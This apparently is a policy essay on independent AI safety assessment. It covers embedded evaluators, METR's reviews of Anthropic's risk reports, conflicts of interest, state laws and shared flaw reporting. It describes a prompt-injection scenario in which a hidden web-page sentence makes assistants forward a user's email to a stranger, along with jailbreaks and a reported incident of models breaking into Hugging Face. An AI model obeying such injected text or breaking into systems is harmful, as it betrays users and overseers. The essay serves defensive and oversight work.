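Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

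The critics are right about the pledge, since Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The restriction on conversations probably matters more than a lack of laptops or desks would, because an employee can mention a problem that an evaluator would not have thought to ask about. Still, Apollo and METR will see training records and unfinished models that outside testers have rarely seen. They should be able to answer some of their questions well, even if they cannot find every problem at OpenAI.

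### How withheld material changed METR's judgement

In August, Anthropic published a risk report that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. A misaligned model pursues something other than what its developer wants. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on October 20. The reviewers had agreed to do the work before the October 15 announcement. They did not have employee-like access and read only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

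Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader with only the public report might therefore have reached the same overall conclusion while trusting the monitoring too much. That mistake would become more dangerous as the models improved. One confidential document was enough to correct it, far less access than the October agreement provides.

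METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in November, used much more non-public data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR used figures in that report to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with this estimate, but "about two" would have been more informative.

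For the November review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider right than the one it described on October 15. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers can then learn how much they are missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning. When a British parliamentary committee asked for METR's full report on AI-assisted research at Anthropic, the company declined because the redacted material could help other developers move faster. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied on December 4 that the committee could receive the report in confidence and asked for it by December 11.

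Redactions don't always hide information the public needs. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and examined five redactions, four of them made to protect intellectual property. It thought publishing the passages would disadvantage Anthropic without significantly improving public understanding of the risk. Readers could learn this only from someone who had seen the passages.

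When assessing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR also read a draft internal review of that report and received answers to more than two dozen questions about it, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). This is much less access than embedded testers have. It works best when the dispute is about what a company has written down, and it depends heavily on the company answering honestly and completely.

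### What access costs and what it can't prove

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that the access companies have promised produces useful results. One obstacle is the number of records. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, which would take one person over 900 years to read at one minute each without stopping. An automatic first scan reduced these to 9.2 million, still more than 17 years of reading, so Anthropic had Claude review them. Evaluators with full access to such an archive would also have to sample it or trust an AI to search it. Either method can miss a rare incident, as Anthropic's first search did.

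Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Tests that require the deepest access are the hardest to repeat. Anyone with an account can try a published jailbreak on a released model, but only another evaluator inside the company can repeat a test on an unreleased one. Deep access therefore lets evaluators check more important claims, but it makes their results harder for others to verify.

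Developers have reasons to limit access. Evaluators who work on site may come across trade secrets unrelated to their task, or evidence of misconduct that exposes the company to lawsuits. They also take up the time of engineers and safety staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they can take out of the building. Contracts can also temporarily bar them from joining a competitor.

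These precautions address much of the security concern. Letting someone examine a secret system on a company computer in a guarded office is generally safer than sending them the material. But a company can also use the precautions to obstruct an evaluator. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that a company grant every request for information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell the evaluator. They also want detailed public reports at least every three months. Under its agreement with Transluce, OpenAI decides each request, though the promise to publish refusals gives it some reason to approve requests.

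### What testers of released products need

Most red teaming of released products requires no inside access. The people trading "Do Anything Now" prompts had no inside information, and Reid Southen needed only a Midjourney account to test whether its image generator copied other people's work. These testers mostly need an account that the company won't close for good-faith research, a request limit high enough to measure how often an attack succeeds, and a way to tell which version of the model they are using.

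Companies could help outside testers more with little effort. They could mark each reply with the exact model version and say whether a filter blocked the answer. They could also keep old versions available long enough for others to repeat a test. Some of this might help attackers, so a company might reasonably withhold details of its filters on biological weapons while giving them for most other subjects.

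Embedding also can't replace these testers, because a company can host only a few evaluators and must vet them all. Six people from METR may be able to find out whether Anthropic's staff respond to alarms, but they won't speak every language Anthropic's customers use. A researcher studying bias in a chatbot's medical advice would gain little from working inside the company that made it.

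## Who pays, who picks the testers and who may publish

Deep access doesn't guarantee a candid report. Six METR staff now work inside Anthropic, but Anthropic chose METR, and no law requires it to keep METR on. Even honest assessors therefore have reasons to judge gently, and they may not notice all of them.

### How the conflicts work

A tester paid by the company can hope for more work if the client is pleased, and the later fees often matter more than the first. An assessor who loses a $100,000 contract after a harsh report also loses next year's contract and the one after that. Only a handful of companies build leading AI models, so a small testing firm can't easily replace a lost client. OpenAI promises that no payment depends on the result, which removes the reward for a particular finding, but testers can still hope to be invited back.

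Bug bounties pay hunters only when they find a flaw, so hunters have reason to exaggerate it, while the company saves money by rating it as less severe. The two sides are therefore more likely to argue over severity and publication than over whether there is anything to report.

A company's choice of tester can bias results even when every tester is honest and unpaid. Suppose five testers would each estimate the company's risk, with errors that follow a bell curve. If the company could foresee the estimates and picked the tester with the lowest, the result would on average be about 1.16 standard deviations too low. Real companies can't predict estimates this well, but they can read each candidate's earlier reports to guess whose will be low.

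Unpaid assessors also depend on the company's goodwill. If managers think a report is unfair, they can answer the next request slowly or give the next project to someone else. An assessor who expects this may ask for less, and readers of the final report would not know.

A tester who owns shares in a company can lose money by publishing a damaging finding about it. If the tester holds $200,000 of stock and the finding lowers the price by 5%, the loss is $10,000. People who leave AI companies often keep shares in them, and some become outside evaluators. An organisation funded by donations can have a similar conflict if its donors invest in the company it tests.

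Friendships and job prospects are harder to regulate, because the field is small and people move between its organisations. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research and later joined OpenAI, which Apollo now assesses. Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests OpenAI's models, before returning to OpenAI in 2025. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gives these details. Such moves spread expertise, and nothing suggests that either person went easy on OpenAI beforehand. But evaluators who see a company as a possible employer have a reason not to antagonise it.

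Secrecy agreements can hide the other conflicts of interest. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with money from OpenAI. Epoch AI's contract prevented it from disclosing the funding until around the time that December when OpenAI announced its o3 model and the model's record score on those problems. FrontierMath is not a red-teaming exercise, but the same kind of clause could hide who paid for a safety test.

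### What happened in auditing

Financial auditing is the closest comparison, because publicly traded companies choose and pay the accounting firms that check their accounts. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding much of its debt.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and made the partner in charge of an audit step aside after five years. It also gave the choice of auditor to a committee of the company's independent directors, though the company still pays the auditor. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. Separate rules forbid auditors to own shares in their clients.

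Researchers disagreed about how much damage the consulting fees had done. *The Relation Between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought more of these services from their auditors. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no link between such fees and whether auditors warned that struggling companies might fail. Auditors also have a reason to stay independent, because they may otherwise lose their reputation or be sued. Studies like these can't settle the question, because they can't show what a different auditor would have written about the same company.

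Experiments offer clearer evidence. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), asked participants to value a company while playing an auditor for its buyer or its seller. The participants' valuations favoured their own side even when the researchers rewarded them for accuracy. They apparently believed their biased figures, so an appeal to professional integrity would probably not have helped.

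The most useful experiment for AI concerned pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial that instead gave some factories a randomly chosen auditor. These auditors were paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accuracy.

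Auditors under the old system often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Those under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers introduced several changes together, so the result doesn't show how much random assignment or pooled payment would achieve alone. The new system also relied on being able to measure the same chimney again, and no comparable instrument exists for the risk that a model will work against its developer.

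### Can METR check companies it depends on?

METR has avoided the conflict of interest that did most to discredit auditors, which is taking payment from the companies they assess. It relies on donations, and its founder, Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it had not accepted payment from leading AI companies for running evaluations. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments. However, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free tokens to run them. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing a company's goodwill could disrupt all three.

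METR also recruits from the same pool as the companies it assesses. Barnes explains that it needs people who understand the newest safety research and who might otherwise work at an AI laboratory. Their knowledge makes METR's judgements better informed, but many of them could plausibly work for a company they assess.

Critics have also pointed to a personal link. In 2022 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's co-chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. This connection is distant and a much weaker reason for doubt than METR's continuing need for access.

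METR accepted conditions in return for that access in its pilot with four companies early this year. Any participant could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that several interesting details supporting its main claims were redacted without a note. However, METR kept control of the final text and sent the companies a draft a week before publication as notice, without asking for their approval.

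The inquiry into how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face drew more criticism. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a page on the forum LessWrong, praised METR and Redwood Research's work but blamed OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wrote that the two groups' future access was "entirely dependent on OpenAI's goodwill", whereas the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes, can demand evidence. In a September letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reporting and research suggesting that the company "may have limited an independent audit of the incident".

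METR's published work, such as its criticism of Anthropic's risk report and monitoring, is the best evidence that it does not only want to please the companies that give it access. If METR refused to work on the companies' terms, it would be more independent but would know much less, and nobody else would automatically get the access it had given up.

This is a good defence of METR's honesty, but it doesn't answer the complaint about power, because METR can't demand a document, delay a launch or stay in the building if a company asks it to leave. METR has tried to correct the impression that it officially oversees the laboratories and would warn the public about anything alarming. Readers can reasonably treat it as a well-informed witness, but not as a regulator.

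### The three dismissals at OpenAI

An assessor who works inside a company also depends on employees being willing to talk. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it. Wang, a programme manager, had co-written the 2020 report *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which recommended third-party audits.

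OpenAI told reporters on October 1 that its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers it fired "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) also reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not publish the specific violations or publicly connect the dismissals with METR, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the company defended its decision again on October 9.

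Korbak says OpenAI told him, aloud and never in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The three deny acting outside the mandates of their jobs. In their letter, published on October 8, Korbak and colleagues say that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was writing its policies as the work went on, and that Korbak tried to follow those policies as they stood at the time.

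The other two cases were different. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that developers could spot misconduct in it. According to the letter, Balesni coordinated this with board members and senior executives, checked in with managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was access to an executive's email. OpenAI had granted that access for recruiting, and Wang says the IT department failed to remove it when asked. According to the letter, Wang opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also deny leaking to The Information, a technology news site, for an article about OpenAI's Astra model. They mention rumours about a shared board-level memo, but say OpenAI never raised it with them.

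Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company is entitled to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets, and it may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing those secrets. But the three accounts are more specific than OpenAI's. Saying that all three people were dismissed for sharing secrets with METR would go beyond what OpenAI has said publicly.

Whichever account is true, the dismissals may deter other employees from talking to assessors, because OpenAI's public statements don't identify the conduct that went beyond what it allows. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to set out how its staff may work with outside safety groups. They also feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with METR.

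That did not happen. OpenAI included METR among its four embedded assessors in November and published rules for the assessors' conversations with employees. The rules are clearer than the situation the letter describes, but they also restrict the informal conversations the three wanted to protect. OpenAI could reduce the fear further by promising not to punish employees who follow the rules when answering an assessor's questions.

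### Disclosure, cooling-off periods and shares

The simplest remedy is to make assessors disclose their conflicts of interest. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors, and standard contracts so that a company can't shop for a lenient auditor. Their co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know these problems well but work for organisations that could gain from more demand for audits.

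The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for evaluations. Transluce will use it in its final report to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. A common format should make companies' terms easier to compare. OpenAI's November protocols for embedded assessors also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

Disclosure would help readers judge some existing arrangements. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of its embedded assessors, for over $5 billion, according to The Information, as cited by Mowshowitz. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a client that might buy the company at that price is more than an ordinary client. Anthropic's evaluator Accenture has a business group that helps other companies adopt Claude,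 which resembles the mixture of auditing and consulting that Congress restricted after Enron.

However, people may not know how to use a disclosure. In an experiment described in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), participants guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the participants didn't discount their advice enough to make up for it.

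Bans on owning shares are easier to enforce and place little burden on assessors, who can sell and invest elsewhere. Cooling-off periods restrict assessors more. A two-year ban on joining a company they have assessed would deter some of the few people able to do the work, particularly if companies pay more. A shorter ban, or one covering only the people who signed the report, would be a reasonable start. None of these rules changes who selects the assessor.

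### Separating the payer from the tester

Under a pooled fund, AI companies would pay a levy and an independent body would use the money to hire testers, so no company would pay its own tester directly. If that body also assigned the testers, companies couldn't choose the most lenient one. This arrangement is close to the Gujarat system, so it has better experimental support than disclosure.

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) draw on financial services, education, public health and science to look for a way to make assessors financially independent of the companies without burdening taxpayers. The paper's four authors all work in AI evaluation, at organisations such as Humane Intelligence and the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in a well-funded market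 for it. But they argue convincingly that the company controls the terms of an evaluation whether it pays for it or merely agrees to it.

A pooled fund moves this power to whoever runs the fund. If companies could stop contributing after a bad year, the fund's managers would face the same pressure testers face now, so contributions would have to be compulsory. The managers would also need enough expertise to tell good testers from poor ones. Random assignment works badly in a field with very few qualified organisations, because each would soon be assigned to the same company again. It could also send a team that specialises in biology to test a company's computer security.

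Brundage and colleagues propose a separate non-profit, modelled on the PCAOB, to check the auditors. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This would address careless auditing, which can persist even if payment reform makes auditors independent. But the new body would need access too, and companies that hesitate to admit one assessor may resist admitting a second.

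A fund of this kind would suit long assessments better than casual testing, because someone who finds a jailbreak one evening can't wait for a committee to assign the work. That person would benefit more from an independent judge of the jailbreak's severity and the payment due than from an independent source of fees.

### What the state laws require

Legislators have mostly chosen to license or register assessors. The usual term is "independent verification organisation", meaning a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues list these laws from 2026:

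| Law | What it provides |
|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | A state agency designates organisations that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Would-be verification organisations must obtain the designation by 2028 |
| California, AB 1405 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut, HB 5222 | A pilot in which the state can select up to five organisations to assess AI systems against its risk standards |
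| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers must undergo independent third-party audits every year from 2028, covering catastrophic risk |

California's framework doesn't oblige any developer to use a designated organisation, so a company can ignore the system or choose whichever qualifying organisation it prefers. Illinois makes audits compulsory, but that does not by itself stop a company from choosing a sympathetic auditor, a problem accounting had for decades.

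According to Kalkar and colleagues' summary, none of these laws specifically requires red teaming. An auditor in Illinois might attack a model to assess catastrophic risk, and a Californian organisation could include red teaming among its documented methods. But either might do much of its work by reading records and interviewing staff. Independent hackers who test products uninvited have no role in the schemes as described.

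The Illinois audits also leave out most of the harms that such hackers look for, since biased medical advice or a copied artwork is unlikely to count as a catastrophe. Kalkar and colleagues criticise current legislation for this focus on catastrophes, and want verification to cover particular uses as well as models. For example, a model that screens job applicants might need an independent check, while the same model drafting emails might not. They would also limit each finding to the version and setting tested, so that a company couldn't use one favourable result to advertise all its products.

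Two federal proposals also focus on catastrophe. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department. A discussion draft from June would have CAISI, the government centre that already tests models, do most of the licensing. Frequent assessments would suit products that change every few weeks, but they would also give the few qualified assessors a lot of repeat business from the companies they assess.

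### Who may publish

A right to publish lets readers judge the tester as well as the company. It also means a company gains less by picking a friendly tester, since it can't be sure that a surprising result will stay private. But the right needs limits. A working jailbreak for biological weapons should stay secret at least until the company has blocked it, and some details of how a model works may never need to be public.

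*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This is similar to coordinated disclosure, and it is reasonable as long as the time is limited. A fixed deadline, with a short extension for dangerous flaws, would prevent a company from delaying publication indefinitely by saying that the repair was unfinished. This arrangement would fit less well when the finding is that managers ignored a warning, since there may be nothing to patch.

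Redaction is harder to control than delay. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to material that only a small internal group may see. These rules make leaks less likely and probably persuade companies to share more. They also prevent the public, and even part of METR's own staff, from checking some of its conclusions.

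Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. They would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. This is a good compromise if someone outside the company receives the full report. If only the board receives it, only the people responsible for the company can compare it with the public version.

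Independent hackers can generally publish what they find unless they have agreed otherwise, but they may give up that freedom when they join a private bounty program. A company that wants both their reports and the public's trust could set a date when the secrecy ends, after which the hacker may describe the flaw, the company's response and the payment. Hackers would lose little by waiting a few months, and the public would learn which companies had fixed the flaws by then.

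## What a shared red-team community would need

Most of the testers described so far report to one company at a time, even though an attack that works on one model often works on its competitors' models too. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues suggested experimenting with a community of AI red teamers from different organisations. Its members would publish good practice, study cases together, hold workshops on new problems and campaign for policies that make red teaming more effective.

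### The 2020 proposal

The main expected benefit of a shared red team was breadth. People who see many companies' systems can learn which attacks are common to all of them and make recommendations to the whole industry, including companies that never joined. Sharing would also spread the team's cost, so a small developer could use better testers than it could afford to hire.

Brundage and colleagues also hoped that companies would share more information with each other about security incidents. A company that reports its own failure risks its reputation, while its competitors get most of the benefit by learning from it, so each company prefers to keep quiet and let others report. They suggested that a neutral body could collect reports under a non-disclosure agreement and remove the company's name. This would help, but there are so few leading AI developers that competitors could often guess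 which one had the incident.

The proposal didn't settle how much of AI the group should cover or how it would handle companies' secrets, and the two questions are connected. Companies that make self-driving cars, for example, have a lot to gain from pooling what they know about attacks, but they compete fiercely and guard their designs. Brundage and colleagues therefore preferred a well-defined subject that matters to several companies over AI in general. If a joint team proved too difficult, companies could at least share tools and information that weren't secret.

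A footnote in the 2020 report warns that collaboration could make everyone's methods too similar and create a false sense of security. If three teams each have a 50% chance of missing a flaw and work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 12.5%. If they use the same attacks and tools, that chance could be close to 50%, yet a company that sees three clean reports will probably feel just as reassured. The community therefore has to share findings without making everyone search the same way.

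In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), Avin, Belfield and colleagues repeated the call for a red-team community and noted that such exchanges were still uncommon. They added that an independent third party could do the red teaming to address antitrust concerns.

### Why antitrust law matters

US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market, without examining their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing how an agreement affects competition in a particular industry. They usually ask whether it leaves consumers worse off.

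Safety is a poor defence against an antitrust charge. Brundage and colleagues cite *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, in which engineers argued that competing on price would make their work unsafe. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court might likewise reject a safety argument from AI companies that agreed to hold back their models until all of them had fixed a flaw.

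Telling a competitor about a jailbreak is much easier to defend, because it makes a product safer without limiting what anyone sells. US authorities also accept that competitors can help consumers by sharing know-how. The risk comes from other information that red teamers learn. An employee of one company who tests another's unreleased model learns what it can do and perhaps when it will launch. An independent body could keep these details to itself and report only the flaw. But using such a body would not make every agreement lawful, and there would still be a problem if it told each company about the others' launch plans.

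This became a public dispute in September 2026. OpenAI revealed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation (Yildirim, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, 2026). Within a week, a lawsuit alleged that those three companies and SpaceXAI had illegally agreed to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

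AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law could allow an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities.

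A red-team community doesn't need an antitrust exemption for coordinating releases, because its members can share flaws without agreeing on how fast any company moves. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, describes several existing routes for collective safety work and argues that companies have more room for it than the debate suggests. Congress could also pass a narrower exemption. A bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July would exempt AI companies only for sharing information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). That would cover most of what red teamers need to tell each other, and it would be harder to abuse than permission to coordinate releases.

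### One form for many recipients

A community also needs a common way to report flaws. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI after comparing 12 reporting systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They found that even experienced AI researchers often didn't know where to send a report. Only three of the 12 systems let reporters stay anonymous: Anthropic's, the CERT Coordination Center's and the AI Incident Database's. Nine offered a route to publication. Eight had some process for sharing reports with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that developers warned their competitors.

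The experts who find flaws wanted a short reporting form, while those who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on. As a compromise, FLARE-AI requires six fields and shows others only when they are relevant.

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the third answer is yes, the form stops the normal submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Otherwise, it uses the first two answers to sort the report into one of four types. For example, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use but nobody has yet used, and a hazard is a flaw that could cause harm without an attacker.

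The reporter then names the affected models, and the form displays the company policies the flaw may violate. Later questions cover who could be hurt, how to reproduce the problem and whether it is already public. The form has separate questions about severity for one person and for society, because academics pointed out that a small falsehood may barely matter to one user but matter a lot when a model repeats it to millions.

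Finally, the form produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the models and the type of flaw. The reporter can download the file and send it themselves, or have FLARE-AI send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases. Contact details are optional, and FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy.

Making it this easy to send reports also makes it easy to waste people's time. curl's maintainers stopped paying for reports after people flooded them with worthless ones written with AI. If a bad report takes 20 minutes to reject, sending it to 12 companies wastes four hours. Security researchers also warned Longpre and colleagues about large numbers of nearly identical reports, and suggested software that finds duplicates by comparing meaning instead of exact wording. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured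 whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up triage. The case for it rests on a convincing diagnosis of the problem and on sessions in which researchers used prototypes to report real flaws.

### One flaw in three companies' models

Suppose a tester discovers that a sentence hidden on a web page makes AI assistants from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI forward the user's email to a stranger. Reporting this to all three companies separately means filling in three forms. Longpre and colleagues' counts give a rough idea of the work:

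| Form | Required fields | All fields |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google, AI vulnerability programme | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 |
| Three separate reports | 17–18 | 26–39 |
| One FLARE-AI report | 6 | 17–30 |

FLARE-AI's shared form cuts the number of required fields by about two-thirds. The reduction is smaller for a careful tester who fills in every field, but the companies get more information, because the form covers 22 kinds and none of the three companies' forms covers more than 12. A tester who also wanted help from the CERT Coordination Center would have to fill in another 13 required fields on its form. With FLARE-AI, the tester could add the center as a recipient instead, though the center might ask follow-up questions.

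FLARE-AI classifies the flaw as a vulnerability because an attacker could use it but nobody has been harmed. The tester reports that the attack worked in 12 of 20 attempts on the first company's assistant, 6 of 20 on the second's and 2 of 20 on the third's. The first two companies reproduce it easily. The third company tries it only 10 times, so there is about a 35% chance that its staff never see it work and dismiss a real flaw.

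A coordinator is useful when a tester reports the same flaw to three companies. If the coordinator knows that two of them have confirmed the flaw, it can urge the third to keep trying to confirm it. It can also tell the second company what the first has learned about the cause, if the first agrees. A form that sends a copy of the report to each company doesn't do this, because each may still deal with the tester separately.

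The companies then choose different repairs. One trains its model on similar attacks, another adds a filter, and the third makes the assistant ask the user before it sends any email. Asking the user is probably the most reliable repair, since it limits the damage even when an attack fools the model, but it makes the assistant more annoying to use. After each company has retested its own repair, the tester should try variations of the attack that the repair wasn't designed for.

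If the first company finishes its repair in a week and announces it, attackers will try the same attack on the other two. The coordinator therefore needs all three to agree on a publication date, with a limit on how long the slowest can delay it. On that date it could publish the general weakness, the success rates before and after the repairs, and advice for users, but withhold the exact attack if one company still had no adequate repair.

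### How a real case went

The CERT Coordination Center has already coordinated the disclosure of jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on many companies' models. Two people reported them in 2025. According to *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), the center notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, and published on April 25. The first five developers therefore had 50 days before publication, but X had only 17.

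The published note contains a statement from only one of the seven, DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in its system's architecture. The note says that various companies changed their services to block the attacks, but doesn't name them. It also lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected, but doesn't list Microsoft among the companies notified. A business using one of these chatbots therefore couldn't tell from the note whether its supplier had fixed anything.

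The case shows that an existing organisation can notify competing AI companies without waiting for a new institution or a change in the law, but that a coordinator can do little when companies don't answer. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes a dedicated Disclosure Coordination Center to send standard reports to everyone affected. Specialised staff might follow up more effectively, but they would have the same difficulty unless companies promised to reply.

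### A shared catalogue of attacks

Reports describe single flaws, but testers also need to know what kinds of attack to try. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues pointed to ATT&CK, a public collection of the methods attackers use against computer networks. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains it, now also runs ATLAS, which documents attacks on AI systems and collects reports of incidents involving any company's products. With a catalogue like this, testers at different companies can use the same names for the same attacks and tell whether they have seen the same problem.

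The form for reporting an incident to MITRE's ATLAS has 53 fields, 15 of them compulsory. It covers 19 kinds of information, more than any of the developers' forms. FLARE-AI could reduce the work by letting a tester write one report and send it to both MITRE and the developer.

ATLAS focuses on what attackers do, so it is less useful to testers looking for harm that can occur without an attacker, such as worse medical advice for one ethnic group. Other collections partly fill this gap. The AI Incident Database gathers cases from the news, and the AI Vulnerability Database covers ethics and performance as well as security. The AI Incident Database probably lacks incidents that never reach the press, which is why Avin and colleagues wanted developers to be able to report anonymously to a trusted third party.

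Any popular catalogue also carries the risk described in the 2020 footnote. If every team works through the same list, developers will train their models to do well on that list. Organisers can reduce the risk by using the catalogue to check for known attacks while asking some testers to ignore it. They can also pay more for a new kind of attack than for another example of an old one. Anthropic's experience suggests that variety is worth paying for, since outside experts broke a filter that Anthropic's bounty hunters could not.

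### Rules for sensitive findings

Members of a community who follow different disclosure rules will soon come into conflict. If one tester publishes a jailbreak that another is keeping secret while a company fixes it, the other tester will be slower to share next time. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to publish a disclosure policy and follow it, which at least lets people see each other's rules before they cooperate.

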